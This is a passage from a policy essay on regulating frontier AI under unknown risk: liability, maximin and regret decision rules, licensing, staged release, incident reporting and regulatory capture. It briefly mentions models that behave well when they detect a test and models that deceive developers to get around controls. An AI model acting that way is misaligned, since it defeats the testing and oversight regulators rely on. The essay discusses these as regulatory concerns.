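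Liability gives the five developers a reason to share the cost. If each paid $10 million, each would come out $10 million ahead. Without liability, they would have no damages to avoid and less reason to cooperate. But each would gain most if the other four paid, and they would have to agree on what to study and trust one another with the results. A developer that made the discovery alone might also keep it secret, since its rivals would face higher damages or premiums.

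Lawsuits can spread some knowledge that companies would not share. When a court finds that a developer should have taken a certain precaution, every other developer can read the judgment without paying for the trial. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum rely on this kind of learning in their argument for negligence liability. A settlement before trial usually prevents this learning, because there is no judgment to read and the parties often agree to keep the evidence confidential.

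Weil suggests prizes, subsidies and direct government spending for research that no developer will pay for. A government that paid for the $50 million project could require the researchers to publish their method, so that all five developers could use it.

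## Precautionary licensing under Knightian uncertainty

Punitive damages and risk fees require someone to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Precautionary licensing seems to avoid this by banning the release of a model until the developer has shown an authority that the model is safe enough. The ban can take effect before anyone knows the odds. Its supporters often appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that society should act against a serious danger without waiting for proof. But a ban also has drawbacks, and whether ignorance of the odds justifies accepting them depends on how an authority should choose when it has no probabilities.

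### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose an authority must choose whether to allow a full release of a new model, allow a staged release that starts with a few customers, or refuse any release. The model has a dangerous hidden ability in the dangerous world but not in the benign world, and nobody has a well-founded probability for either. The payoffs are illustrative and show benefit to society minus harm.

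| Choice | Benign world | Dangerous world | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staged release | 70 | −80 | −80 | 80 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The maximin rule picks the option with the least bad worst result. That is no release, which cannot lose anything.

Under minimax regret, an authority chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's payoff and that of the best option for the world that turns out to be real. Refusing a benign model has a regret of 100. Staged release has a regret of 30 if the model is benign, because full release would have been better, and 80 if it is dangerous, because refusal would have been better. The authority therefore chooses staged release.

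A third rule, known as the Hurwicz criterion, takes a weighted average of the best and worst results:

(1−α)·best result + α·worst result

Here α measures how pessimistic the authority is. Chakravarty and Kelsey's formula for injurers reduces to this one when the injurer puts no trust in its best guess. Full release scores 100 − 1,100α, staged release scores 70 − 150α, and no release scores zero. The authority therefore chooses full release if α is below about 0.032, staged release if α is between about 0.032 and about 0.47, and no release if α is higher.

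Expected value gives the same thresholds, with the chance of danger in place of α. Full release is best when that chance is below about 3.2 percent, staged release up to about 47 percent, and no release above that. The two calculations match because there are only two worlds, but evidence could show that a probability is wrong, whereas α is how cautious the authority has chosen to be.

Not knowing the odds is therefore not enough to justify a ban; an authority also needs a reason to prefer maximin or to be very pessimistic. But under maximin, the authority would refuse the model even if full release were worth a million in the benign world and lost only 1 in the dangerous one. Under minimax regret, removing one option can reverse the ranking of the other two for no good reason. If a law ruled out full release, the best possible result in the benign world would fall to 70. The largest regret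 from refusing would then be 70, against 80 for staged release, so the authority would switch to refusing.

Treating both worlds as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because the decision then depends on how the worlds are divided. With two worlds, full release would score −450, staged release −5 and no release zero, so the authority would narrowly refuse release. If the benign world were split into two versions and all three worlds given equal odds, staged release would score highest, at 20. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) calls the equal-odds principle essentially arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the odds have no reason to think they are equal.

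An authority can often put limits on a probability without knowing where it lies between them. Sunstein calls this "bounded uncertainty". In his example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth having wherever the true figure lies. Similarly, if experts agreed that the chance of the dangerous world was between 5 and 40 percent, staged release would have the highest expected value throughout that range, and they would not have to agree on an exact probability.

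### When maximin is reasonable

Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, starts from the philosopher John Rawls's view that maximin makes sense only when three conditions hold. The odds must be unknown or extremely doubtful, the chooser must care very little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must risk outcomes the chooser could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, one option brings either $100 or being shot, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If they had no idea of the odds, most people would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Without that condition, an authority would have to guard against anything someone could imagine, but applying it still requires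 a rough judgement of probability.

Sunstein objects that real policy rarely looks like this, because the lost gains usually matter a great deal. Gardiner applied his principle to climate change and genetically modified crops, and the social theorist Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein thinks the crop and nuclear power examples now look badly out of date. He also defends maximin against the common criticism that it assumes people are infinitely averse to risk, replying that this criticism assumes people have probabilities to work with.

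Some economists argue that people always have probabilities, because their choices imply them. For instance, an authority that chose staged release in the table would be acting as if the chance of danger were between 3.2 and 47 percent. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, but this doesn't show that the dogs, or the authority, have good evidence for them. He does accept that regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the odds.

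Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society would lose by avoiding it. Officials can often give rough answers to both questions without knowing any odds. If a new technology could bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a $10 million loss, maximin would ban it, which would be foolish unless the $10 million mattered enormously. He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the options' gains do not differ hugely, and caution does not cause very large losses.

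In the table, these conditions support refusing full release much more than refusing staged release. Moving from full to staged release gives up 30 in the benign world to avoid 920 of loss in the dangerous one. Moving from staged release to refusal gives up another 70 to avoid only 80. Sunstein also mentions experiments in which most people, asked how to distribute goods, wanted the highest average that left nobody below a minimum. An authority could likewise reject any option that might lose more than 100 and choose the most promising of the rest, which would be staged release.

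This holds only if staging limits the damage. If one early customer could use the model to start an epidemic, a staged release might also lose 1,000, making it no safer than full release and less useful. The minimax-regret choice would then change to no release. Full release would have the highest expected value if the probability that the model is dangerous were below about 9 percent, and no release would have the highest above that. The case for refusing a licence is therefore strongest for harms that a small first release cannot contain and for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall.

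Sunstein ends by supporting strong protective measures against catastrophes with unknown odds, including those from AI, where waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts the risk that society will take too many precautions as a result. But he says that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. His argument supports strict rules for particular releases more than a general ban.

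### How a licence would work

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes how this disaster led to a 1938 law that required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Licensing is best at catching hazards like this one, which was knowable but which nobody had looked for.

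Under the proposed method, called approval regulation, a developer may not train or release a covered model without a regulator's approval. The design has five phases and mainly follows the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft.

| Phase | What the developer provides | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The amount of computing it plans to use for training | Whether the model needs a certificate |
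| Before training | The design, predictions of the model's abilities, safety measures and security of the data centres | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Test results at intervals and a plan for the final experiments | Whether training may continue and what the finished model must satisfy |
| Compliance | Results of the experiments and an argument that they meet each requirement | Whether, and under what conditions, the developer may deploy the model |
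| After deployment | Further test results and reports of incidents | Whether to suspend or revoke the certificate |

Under a licence, the developer has the burden of proof throughout, whereas in court it often falls on the injured person. The burden matters more when nobody understands the hazard, because whoever bears it is then less likely to meet it.

How much the developer has to prove matters as much as who has to prove it. If the developer had to rule out every possible danger, no model would ever pass and the licence would amount to a ban. *Certified Safe* instead proposes that the regulator write a list of requirements for each model and that the developer show with high confidence that they are met. For space launches, the FAA can require the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to stay below 0.0001, but frontier AI has no accident record that would support such a figure.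 One alternative in the proposal is to require that risk be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable, provided that it is below a clearly unacceptable level. The regulator would then decide what is reasonable, much as a court does under negligence law.

A licence required before training can cover a company's internal use of a model. One that covered only public release would not have applied to the weeks in which Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview. Licensing before training also lets the regulator require protection against theft before the model exists. Even so, *Certified Safe* regards secret use inside a company as one of the hardest problems to prevent, and recommends protecting employees who report it.

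A developer might also cheat on the tests. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators found out when an employee defied his supervisors. The proposal would give the regulator complete access to the model and let it repeat a sample of experiments without telling the developer in advance which ones. This would help against a dishonest company, but less against a model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test, since it might behave the same way in the regulator's own tests.

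Deciding which models to cover is hard too. *Certified Safe* suggests covering models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but acknowledges that such a threshold goes out of date as methods improve. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. A fixed threshold would eventually let dangerous models through without review.

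### Dangers missing from the list

The most serious difficulty is writing the list of requirements, because a regulator can test only for dangers that someone has thought of. Aviation regulators can learn from decades of crashes, but according to *Certified Safe*, a list for frontier AI could omit harms that nobody foresees until they happen. Regulators may also assume that future harms will be no worse than past ones, or miss how two apparently manageable faults can combine. According to the proposal, its scheme is unlikely to work without much better methods for writing the list.

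Adding a test to the earlier table shows how much depends on this. Suppose society loses 10 in money and delay from the test, and every benign model passes. The figures for the dangerous world are averages.

| Test and release | Benign world | Dangerous world |
|---|---|---|
| The test catches every dangerous model; full release for models that pass | 90 | −10 |
| The test misses one dangerous model in ten; full release for models that pass | 90 | −110 |
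| The test misses one dangerous model in ten; staged release for models that pass | 60 | −18 |

With a perfect test, licensing does better in both worlds than a staged release without a test. But if the test misses more than 7 percent of dangerous models, full release after a pass loses more in the dangerous world than an untested staged release. Combining the imperfect test with a staged release cuts the largest regret to 40, half that of staged release alone. However, nobody can estimate how often a test misses unimagined dangers, so the regulator could not tell which row applied.

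A regulator that strictly followed maximin would refuse a model at once rather than use even the perfect test, because the worst case of testing is paying 10 to learn that the model is dangerous and then refusing it anyway. An authority that offers licences therefore already gives some weight to the possible benefits.

Defenders of licensing can reply that some requirements protect against dangers that nobody has listed. American aircraft must have a way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. Its drafters had to foresee that pilots might be unable to fly, but not whether the cause would be food poisoning, fumes or something else. A licence could require the developer of a hosted model to show that it can detect serious misuse and shut the model down quickly. If those safeguards work, they limit the loss whatever unforeseen ability the model turns out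 to have.

Such evidence of control is most convincing for hosted models that do harm gradually. It is weak if the damage takes minutes or the developer has published the weights. It may also become outdated, since Anthropic itself warns that its current methods could fail with much more advanced models.

The licence could also test how well the developer understands its own model. *Certified Safe* would require the developer to predict a range for each of the model's abilities at several points during training. If the results fall outside these ranges, the developer must revise its predictions and may need stronger security. In extreme cases, the regulator can stop the training. A developer that keeps getting its predictions wrong probably does not understand the model well enough, whatever the particular danger is. Accurate predictions are weaker evidence of safety, because they cover only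 abilities that someone has decided to measure. The proposal may also accept wide ranges for unusual models, which are the most likely to cause surprises.

A license could also require a margin of safety. *Certified Safe* proposes safeguards that would still work if the model turned out somewhat more capable than expected, and reports that AI companies' own policies contain this idea. Engineers can build a bridge to carry twice its expected load because they measure load and strength in the same units, but nobody knows how much stronger a safeguard must be to withstand a model with twice the hacking skill. The margin would also have to be large, because AISI's network tests showed that hacking success can jump sharply from one model to the next.

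Kovac (2021), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards*, treats unforeseen dangers as a reason to regulate. If AI develops in ways its designers did not intend, the people legally responsible may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay damages, and tort law may then neither deter carelessness nor compensate victims. Kovac concludes that the debate comes down to finding efficient safety regulation that applies before harm occurs. Kovac also advises against making AI systems legal persons, which fits the argument because a system responsible for its own accidents would probably own nothing.

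Kovac's argument gives a good reason to doubt liability, but a regulator that has not thought of a hazard cannot write a rule against it either. The argument therefore supports general requirements, such as a working shutdown procedure, more strongly than a long list of specific tests. A regulator can enforce a general requirement without naming the hazard, even against a developer that could never pay for the harm.

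### What a refusal can cost

Licensing postpones the need to estimate how likely the danger is, but does not remove it. Suppose a review delays release by three months and reduces a benign model's benefits from 100 to 75. Even if the review catches every dangerous model, it is better than immediate full release only when the chance of danger is above about 2.4 percent. A longer review is justified only if the chance is higher. The authority therefore needs at least a rough idea of the odds to decide how long a review should last.

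A licensing agency may also have its own reasons to be too strict, since victims will blame it for approving a dangerous model, but the people who would have benefited from a useful model it refused may never find out. Sunstein makes the related point that strict rules against an uncertain danger from genetically modified food could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. *Certified Safe* lists slower innovation and the burden on small companies among the problems that a licensing scheme would have to manage.

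Precaution against one danger can leave society exposed to others. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown odds and an equal number of lesser but still very bad hazards, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. Under maximin, the society would eliminate the catastrophes first, but eliminating even one might leave it no resources for the hazards that are almost certain to occur. A licensing agency with few experts would have the same problem if those experts spent all their time on remote scenarios while criminals used existing models for fraud.

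Refusing to license a model may also do little good if someone else releases a similar one. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) counts the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the developers of frontier models. An American licensing requirement would not stop them from releasing a model in China. If a similar model is released, the payoff from refusing is no longer zero in the dangerous world.

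Suppose a foreign developer will release a model with the same hidden ability a year later, whatever the authority decides. That release will do 300 of damage if nobody has prepared, but only 100 if a staged release at home has given companies time to repair their software. In the dangerous world, refusing now yields −300 and a staged release −180, so the staged release is better even under maximin. Anthropic had a similar reason for giving Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software.

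The conclusion changes if early access does not help anyone prepare. The foreign release then does 300 of damage in either case, and a staged release at home adds 80. Refusing a license is still safer, but it prevents only 80 of the 380 in total harm. How much a foreign release weakens the case for licensing therefore depends on whether defenders can use early access to prepare, which is probably easier to judge for software flaws than for biological weapons.

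### Release decisions in the United States

The United States has no formal licensing scheme for frontier models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework. As Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes, the order imposes no licensing or preclearance requirement, and it explicitly states it does not authorise one. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

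Under the federal framework, developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access* reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days, and that a classified benchmark will be used to determine which models are covered. Thirty days is a short time to discover an unknown hazard. The 1938 drug law gave officials 60 days to reject a medicine, and Congress raised this to 180 after the thalidomide disaster.

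In practice the government has gone further than the order suggests. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, argues that the government has created a licensing system in all but name. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to. In July the news site Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could launch the model broadly.

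Conner has a good case that the government controlled the timing of these releases. OpenAI had already seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement was not entirely voluntary. But this control is much cruder than the system in *Certified Safe*. There is no public list of what a developer has to prove, and no statute sets a deadline or gives the developer a right of appeal.

The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered. Outside experts therefore cannot point out dangers that the government's tests overlook, and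 finding these gaps is the hardest part of licensing when no one knows the hazards.

Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer cannot easily prepare for requirements it has never seen. Conner also worries about favouritism, since a president could delay one company's model and approve a rival's without giving a reason.

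He wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, but with compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These checks would make the power harder to abuse, and publishing the requirements would let outsiders suggest additions. The government could still keep some tests secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

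## Adaptive regulation: staged release, reporting and revision

Under licensing, the regulator makes its main decision before release, when it knows least about the model. Adaptive regulation postpones part of that decision. A developer might release a model to a few customers first, report what goes wrong and expand only if the evidence is reassuring, while the regulator revises its requirements as it learns.

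### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why even someone who does not mind risk should hesitate before doing something irreversible, using the development of wild land as their example. People may later discover that the land is worth more in its natural state, and developing it now destroys their chance to act on that discovery. The value of keeping that chance is called option value.

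Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. In each of two periods, a full release is worth 50 to society if the model is safe and −500 if it is dangerous, so its expected value per period is −5. Suppose also that any use in the first period reveals whether the model is dangerous.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
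| Full release that nobody can withdraw | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Full release, withdrawn if dangerous | −5 | 45 | 40 |
| Pilot with a tenth of users, then full release if safe | −0.5 | 45 | 44.5 |

Being able to withdraw the model is worth 50, because it avoids a 10 percent chance of losing 500 in the second period. A pilot adds another 4.5, because it gives the regulator the same information at a tenth of the expected loss. The regulator should order a pilot if it can, and ban the model if the only alternative is an irrevocable release.

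This pilot is better than both a ban and an irrevocable release whenever the chance of danger is between about 4.5 and 52 percent, so the regulator doesn't need to know that it is exactly 10 percent. That makes pilots attractive when experts agree only on a wide range for the chance of danger.

The prospect of learning does not always favour caution, however. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich (2000) studied a society that consumes something that may cause damage later, while scientists investigate how bad the damage will be. Better knowledge will let people adjust, and this can justify taking more risk today. In their model, the prospect of learning favours caution only if people's prudence (how strongly an uncertain future makes them hold something back) is more than twice their aversion to risk. The table contains a simple case in which learning favours more risk. A full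 release is a good idea only if people can act on what they learn by withdrawing the model.

### Pilots that miss the danger

The figure of 44.5 assumes that the pilot always reveals a danger. If it does so only with probability r, and the developer expands whenever the pilot is quiet, the expected total is

50r − 5.5

The pilot has a positive value only if r, the share of dangers it catches, is above 0.11. Its value is 9.5 if it catches 30 percent of dangers and 24.5 if it catches 60 percent. Running the pilot costs only 0.5, so in this example it makes sense to spend heavily on monitoring it closely.

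The required r also depends on the chance of danger. If that chance is 20 percent instead of 10, the pilot must catch at least 66 percent of dangers for expansion to be worthwhile. A regulator with an imperfect pilot therefore needs a better estimate of that chance than one with a perfect pilot.

Rare harms are the hardest to catch in a pilot. If a dangerous model seriously harms one customer in 100,000, a pilot with 10,000 customers has only a 9.5 percent chance of including anyone harmed. That is too low to justify expanding in the original example. A 95 percent chance would require about 300,000 customers.

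The hazards that a staged release reveals also depend on who gets early access. The organisations that received Mythos Preview for defensive work, for example, are unlikely to reveal what criminals would do with it. Hired testers can imitate criminals, but only if they think of the same tricks. Neither group will reveal a harm that takes years to appear.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on slow adoption

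Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the same problem for a technology that can spread through a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, some sectors that switched will be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to remove language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

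The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely it is that a disaster is coming. If the initial probability is μ and a disaster would arrive at an average rate of λ per year, the probability after t quiet years is

μe^(−λt) / (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ)

The paper's illustration assumes that μ, the initial probability of a disaster, is 20 percent and that a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8.4 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3.3 percent after 40. Sectors that would suffer the least damage should switch to the new technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. The illustration also assumes that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output and that half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back. On these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves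 by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

A better technology should spread more slowly, but only if the damage from misuse would be larger than the technology's output. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Also, when a technology improves quickly, much of its benefit lies in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it. For smaller harms, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

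The figures of 40 and 60 years are not a forecast, because Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the numbers they use. Their model also assumes that everyone agrees on the initial odds, and people do not agree on them for frontier AI.

They also find that companies left to themselves adopt too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this, but it would generally have to differ between sectors. A simpler policy is to let sectors with little potential for damage adopt freely and make the rest wait until a set date. The regulator then has to know roughly which uses are most dangerous, though not how likely a disaster is in each.

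### Gans on learning from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. They justify this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite assumption, that people discover harms only through use. In his model, the chance of discovering a danger in the first period equals the share of full adoption reached by then.

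On that assumption, a pilot with a tenth of users would reveal a danger only 10 percent of the time. In the two-period example, expanding after a pilot that revealed no danger would be worth −0.5, while a full release that the developer can withdraw would still be worth 40. Gans finds that when adoption is reversible, the best choice is always full adoption or none. The chance to learn can even justify a release that would not otherwise be worthwhile. In the example, a full release with only one period is worthwhile if the chance of danger is below 9.1 percent, and adding a second period in which to use the knowledge raises that threshold to 16.7 percent.

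The result is less extreme if nobody can take the model back from those who already have it. In the example, the best first step is then to release it to 45 percent of users, for an expected total of about 5. Someone who would otherwise have refused any release should therefore allow some to learn from it, while someone who thought the model was probably safe enough for everyone may have reason to limit the first release.

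If a laboratory could discover the danger during the first period without release, waiting would be worth 45, more than any option in the table. So the disagreement is mainly about where knowledge comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman accept in their conclusion that early adoption may teach people about misuse, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans accepts that laboratory tests could be the cheapest way to learn, but notes that they can miss how people change their behaviour. For example, AI may demotivate students by making assessment harder, but it may also give them new ways to learn, and a short trial could easily miss which effect is larger in the long term.

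How much testing can reveal before a frontier model is released depends on the hazard. AISI found in four days, without a public release, that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into AISI's hardest simulated network. This supports delaying the release of models that may have dangerous skills, provided someone tests them during the delay. It is much harder to learn in a laboratory how months of conversation with a chatbot affect a lonely teenager.

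In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments rather than a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. Under his formal assumption, a small experiment would seldom find any harms, so this advice works only if the experimenters detect far more than would be expected from the number of users. They would need good logs, quick reports and people looking for problems.

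In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans models two competing versions of a technology, either of which may prove harmful once people use it. He finds that liability often does better than restricting one version in advance, because companies that expect to pay for any harm take it into account while they can still learn about it. The argument is weaker if the companies cannot pay or victims don't sue.

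The same paper describes how a choice can become hard to reverse even when nothing physically prevents it. The US Navy's choice of light-water reactors for submarines led companies to develop that design for civilian power, and other designs fell behind. Similarly, a regulator with the legal power to withdraw a frontier model may hesitate to do so once thousands of hospitals and banks depend on it.

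### What developers must report

Regulators can learn from a pilot or from wider use only if someone tells them what happened. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which outsiders could not otherwise observe. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act creates similar duties and allows 72 hours to report an incident.

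California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or an actual catastrophe. The main exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's database without deceiving its developer or physically hurting anyone might not count. Yet regulators could learn the most from such events, because they reveal a danger before it has done much harm.

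The European Union goes further. As Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues explain in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The duty to reduce risks matters because reporting alone does not make a model safer.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It says each of the three leading developers has gone back on or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. California's law would not necessarily prevent this, because a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The public would at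 least learn of the change, and a court could later consider the justification when deciding whether the developer had been careful.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers as companies rather than regulating particular models or uses. They consider reducing uncertainty about the risks one of regulation's chief tasks, and perhaps the chief one for now. At a minimum, a company might have to disclose important facts about its training, safety tests and riskiest internal uses of AI, and report when a dangerous ability had plausibly emerged in one of its models, even if no one had yet been hurt.

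Ball explains in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* why companies are a more stable target for regulation than models. Developers alter their models almost weekly, and laws with thresholds based on a model's characteristics failed to anticipate "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from additional training after the main run. But a law that regulates companies needs some test of their size, and a small company that makes a dangerous change to an open-weight model could fall outside the law.

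### Rules that change too slowly

Learning about a hazard is useful only if someone acts on it in time. In the two-period example, a full release that the regulator can withdraw is worth 40. If the regulator sees the danger after the first period but takes all of the second period to order a withdrawal, the value falls to −10, the same as for an irrevocable release.

What happens while the regulator is still deciding therefore matters. Suppose it never reaches a decision after the pilot. If the model stays limited to a tenth of users, the expected total is −1. If the developer may expand unless the regulator objects, it is −5.5. Keeping the limit is safer in this example, but it gives up the 45 that society could have gained by expanding only if the model was safe. A slow regulator can therefore lose most of the benefit of a pilot even if it never approves a dangerous model.

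American legislation is likely to change more slowly than the models. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 proposal that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 200-fold in that time.

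Some laws include a way to revise them. California's act requires a state department to recommend changes to its main definitions each year, though only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new act of Parliament. These provisions help keep the most capable models covered by the law, but they don't establish which safety measures the regulator should require.

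Schuett and colleagues suggest beginning with general principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and adding detailed rules as regulators learn more. A principle goes out of date more slowly than a prescribed test, but it costs more to enforce and leaves developers less certain of what they must do. Schuett and colleagues therefore want regulators to supervise developers closely and build expertise urgently. They assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, but an inexpert regulator applying a broad principle may have much the same difficulty as a jury deciding what counts as reasonable care.

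Liability could also provide a standard that revises itself. Ramakrishnan suggests that a legislature consider penalties for a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used, if that precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. The standard would rise as soon as one developer adopted a better precaution. It would not help if every developer overlooked the same precaution, and a developer would face the penalty only after the catastrophe, when it might be unable to pay.

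### Regulators that depend on the industry

Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that industry can influence an agency more easily than it can influence many separate courts. Adaptive regulation may be especially vulnerable to this kind of capture because the regulator repeatedly has to decide whether the evidence justifies a change, and most of that evidence comes from the companies that want to expand.

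Outside experts are only a partial safeguard. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the laboratories founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, and suspects that many of these founders still have a financial interest in their old employers. The organisations also rely on the laboratories' goodwill for access to models. A legal right of access would remove that dependence. Rules on conflicts of interest could address the financial ties, but such rules would shrink an already small pool of experts.

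A 2026 proposal on Lawfare would create a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to obey. Developers could appeal against its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The proposal treats capture as one of the main objections and relies on the organisation's governance and its relationship with the supervisor to prevent it. The organisation could understand the technology well and revise its rules quickly. But if all its members wanted to avoid an expensive precaution, only the supervisor could insist on it, and the supervisor would probably know less than they did.

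### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

Ball's plan relies on competition between private bodies. The government would authorise several of them to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose certification would get the protection from misuse claims mentioned earlier. According to *Liability for misuse of models*, a discussion of the plan on the forum LessWrong, the government would place few restrictions on how these bodies worked, beyond ad hoc oversight and periodic licence reviews. Ball intends the arrangement for the transition to advanced AI and expects that something different may replace it.

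The plan would remove some of the incentive to learn. In the earlier example, a developer can spend $5 million to test for a fault that could cause $200 million of harm. The threat of damages makes the test worthwhile if victims sue over more than 30 percent of the harm. But if the fault causes harm only when criminals exploit it, a certified developer would owe nothing. It would then have no liability reason to run the test unless its certifier had thought of the test and required it.

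The loss is smaller where liability is too weak to make the developer run the test. If victims sue over less than 30 percent of the harm, the developer would skip the test unless certification required it, so a certifier that insisted on it would add to what people know. Certification could also make developers less afraid to keep records of dangerous misuse, since victims could no longer use the records to win damages. Ball notes that a certifier could also pass safety information between rivals, who might break competition law if they exchanged it directly.

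Protection from lawsuits would also mean fewer trials and insurance claims over misuse, and so less public evidence of how it happens. Competition between certifiers is unlikely to make up for this quickly. If a strict certifier's clients together average one serious incident every 20 years, and a lax certifier's clients average one every 10 years, there is a 47 percent chance that neither group will have an incident in the first five years. Until an incident occurs, the two certifiers' records would look equally good, and developers could choose the lax one for its lower costs.

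A legislature could reduce these losses by limiting the protection to dangers that the developer had properly investigated and reported. A developer that hid a near miss would then remain liable if a similar misuse later hurt someone. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislatures to be careful about any rule that lets compliance with regulation block lawsuits. Courts normally treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care, which gives a developer a reason to look for dangers that the official tests don't cover.

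### Whether liability should come first

People who agree that knowledge of AI risk is immature still disagree about what the law should do first. In 2024 Ramakrishnan took the limited knowledge as a reason to build on tort law before imposing detailed rules. In Weil's 2025 account, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier thought it premature to rely even on existing tort law while the norms of AI were still forming, and supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules.

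By 2026 Ramakrishnan had changed his mind because dangerous capabilities were emerging, even though no one understood the risks much better. The two-period example shows why this could justify the change. Suppose a dangerous model would do 50 in damage per period instead of 500. With the same 10 percent chance of danger, an immediate full release that the developer can withdraw is worth 85, and a pilot only 49. Society can then reasonably learn from accidents and let courts deal with them. At 500 the pilot is better, even though the estimated chance of danger is still 10 percent.

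Ramakrishnan's new position is therefore consistent with the old one, but it supports some kinds of regulation more than others. Ignorance of the hazards is still a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but it is a much weaker objection to his current proposal to require developers to investigate their models and let independent experts check the work.

Relying on liability first is also dangerous after a disaster, because a developer that expects a ruinous judgment may take larger risks before the trial, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan worries that a frontier developer in this position might try to build more powerful AI even faster.

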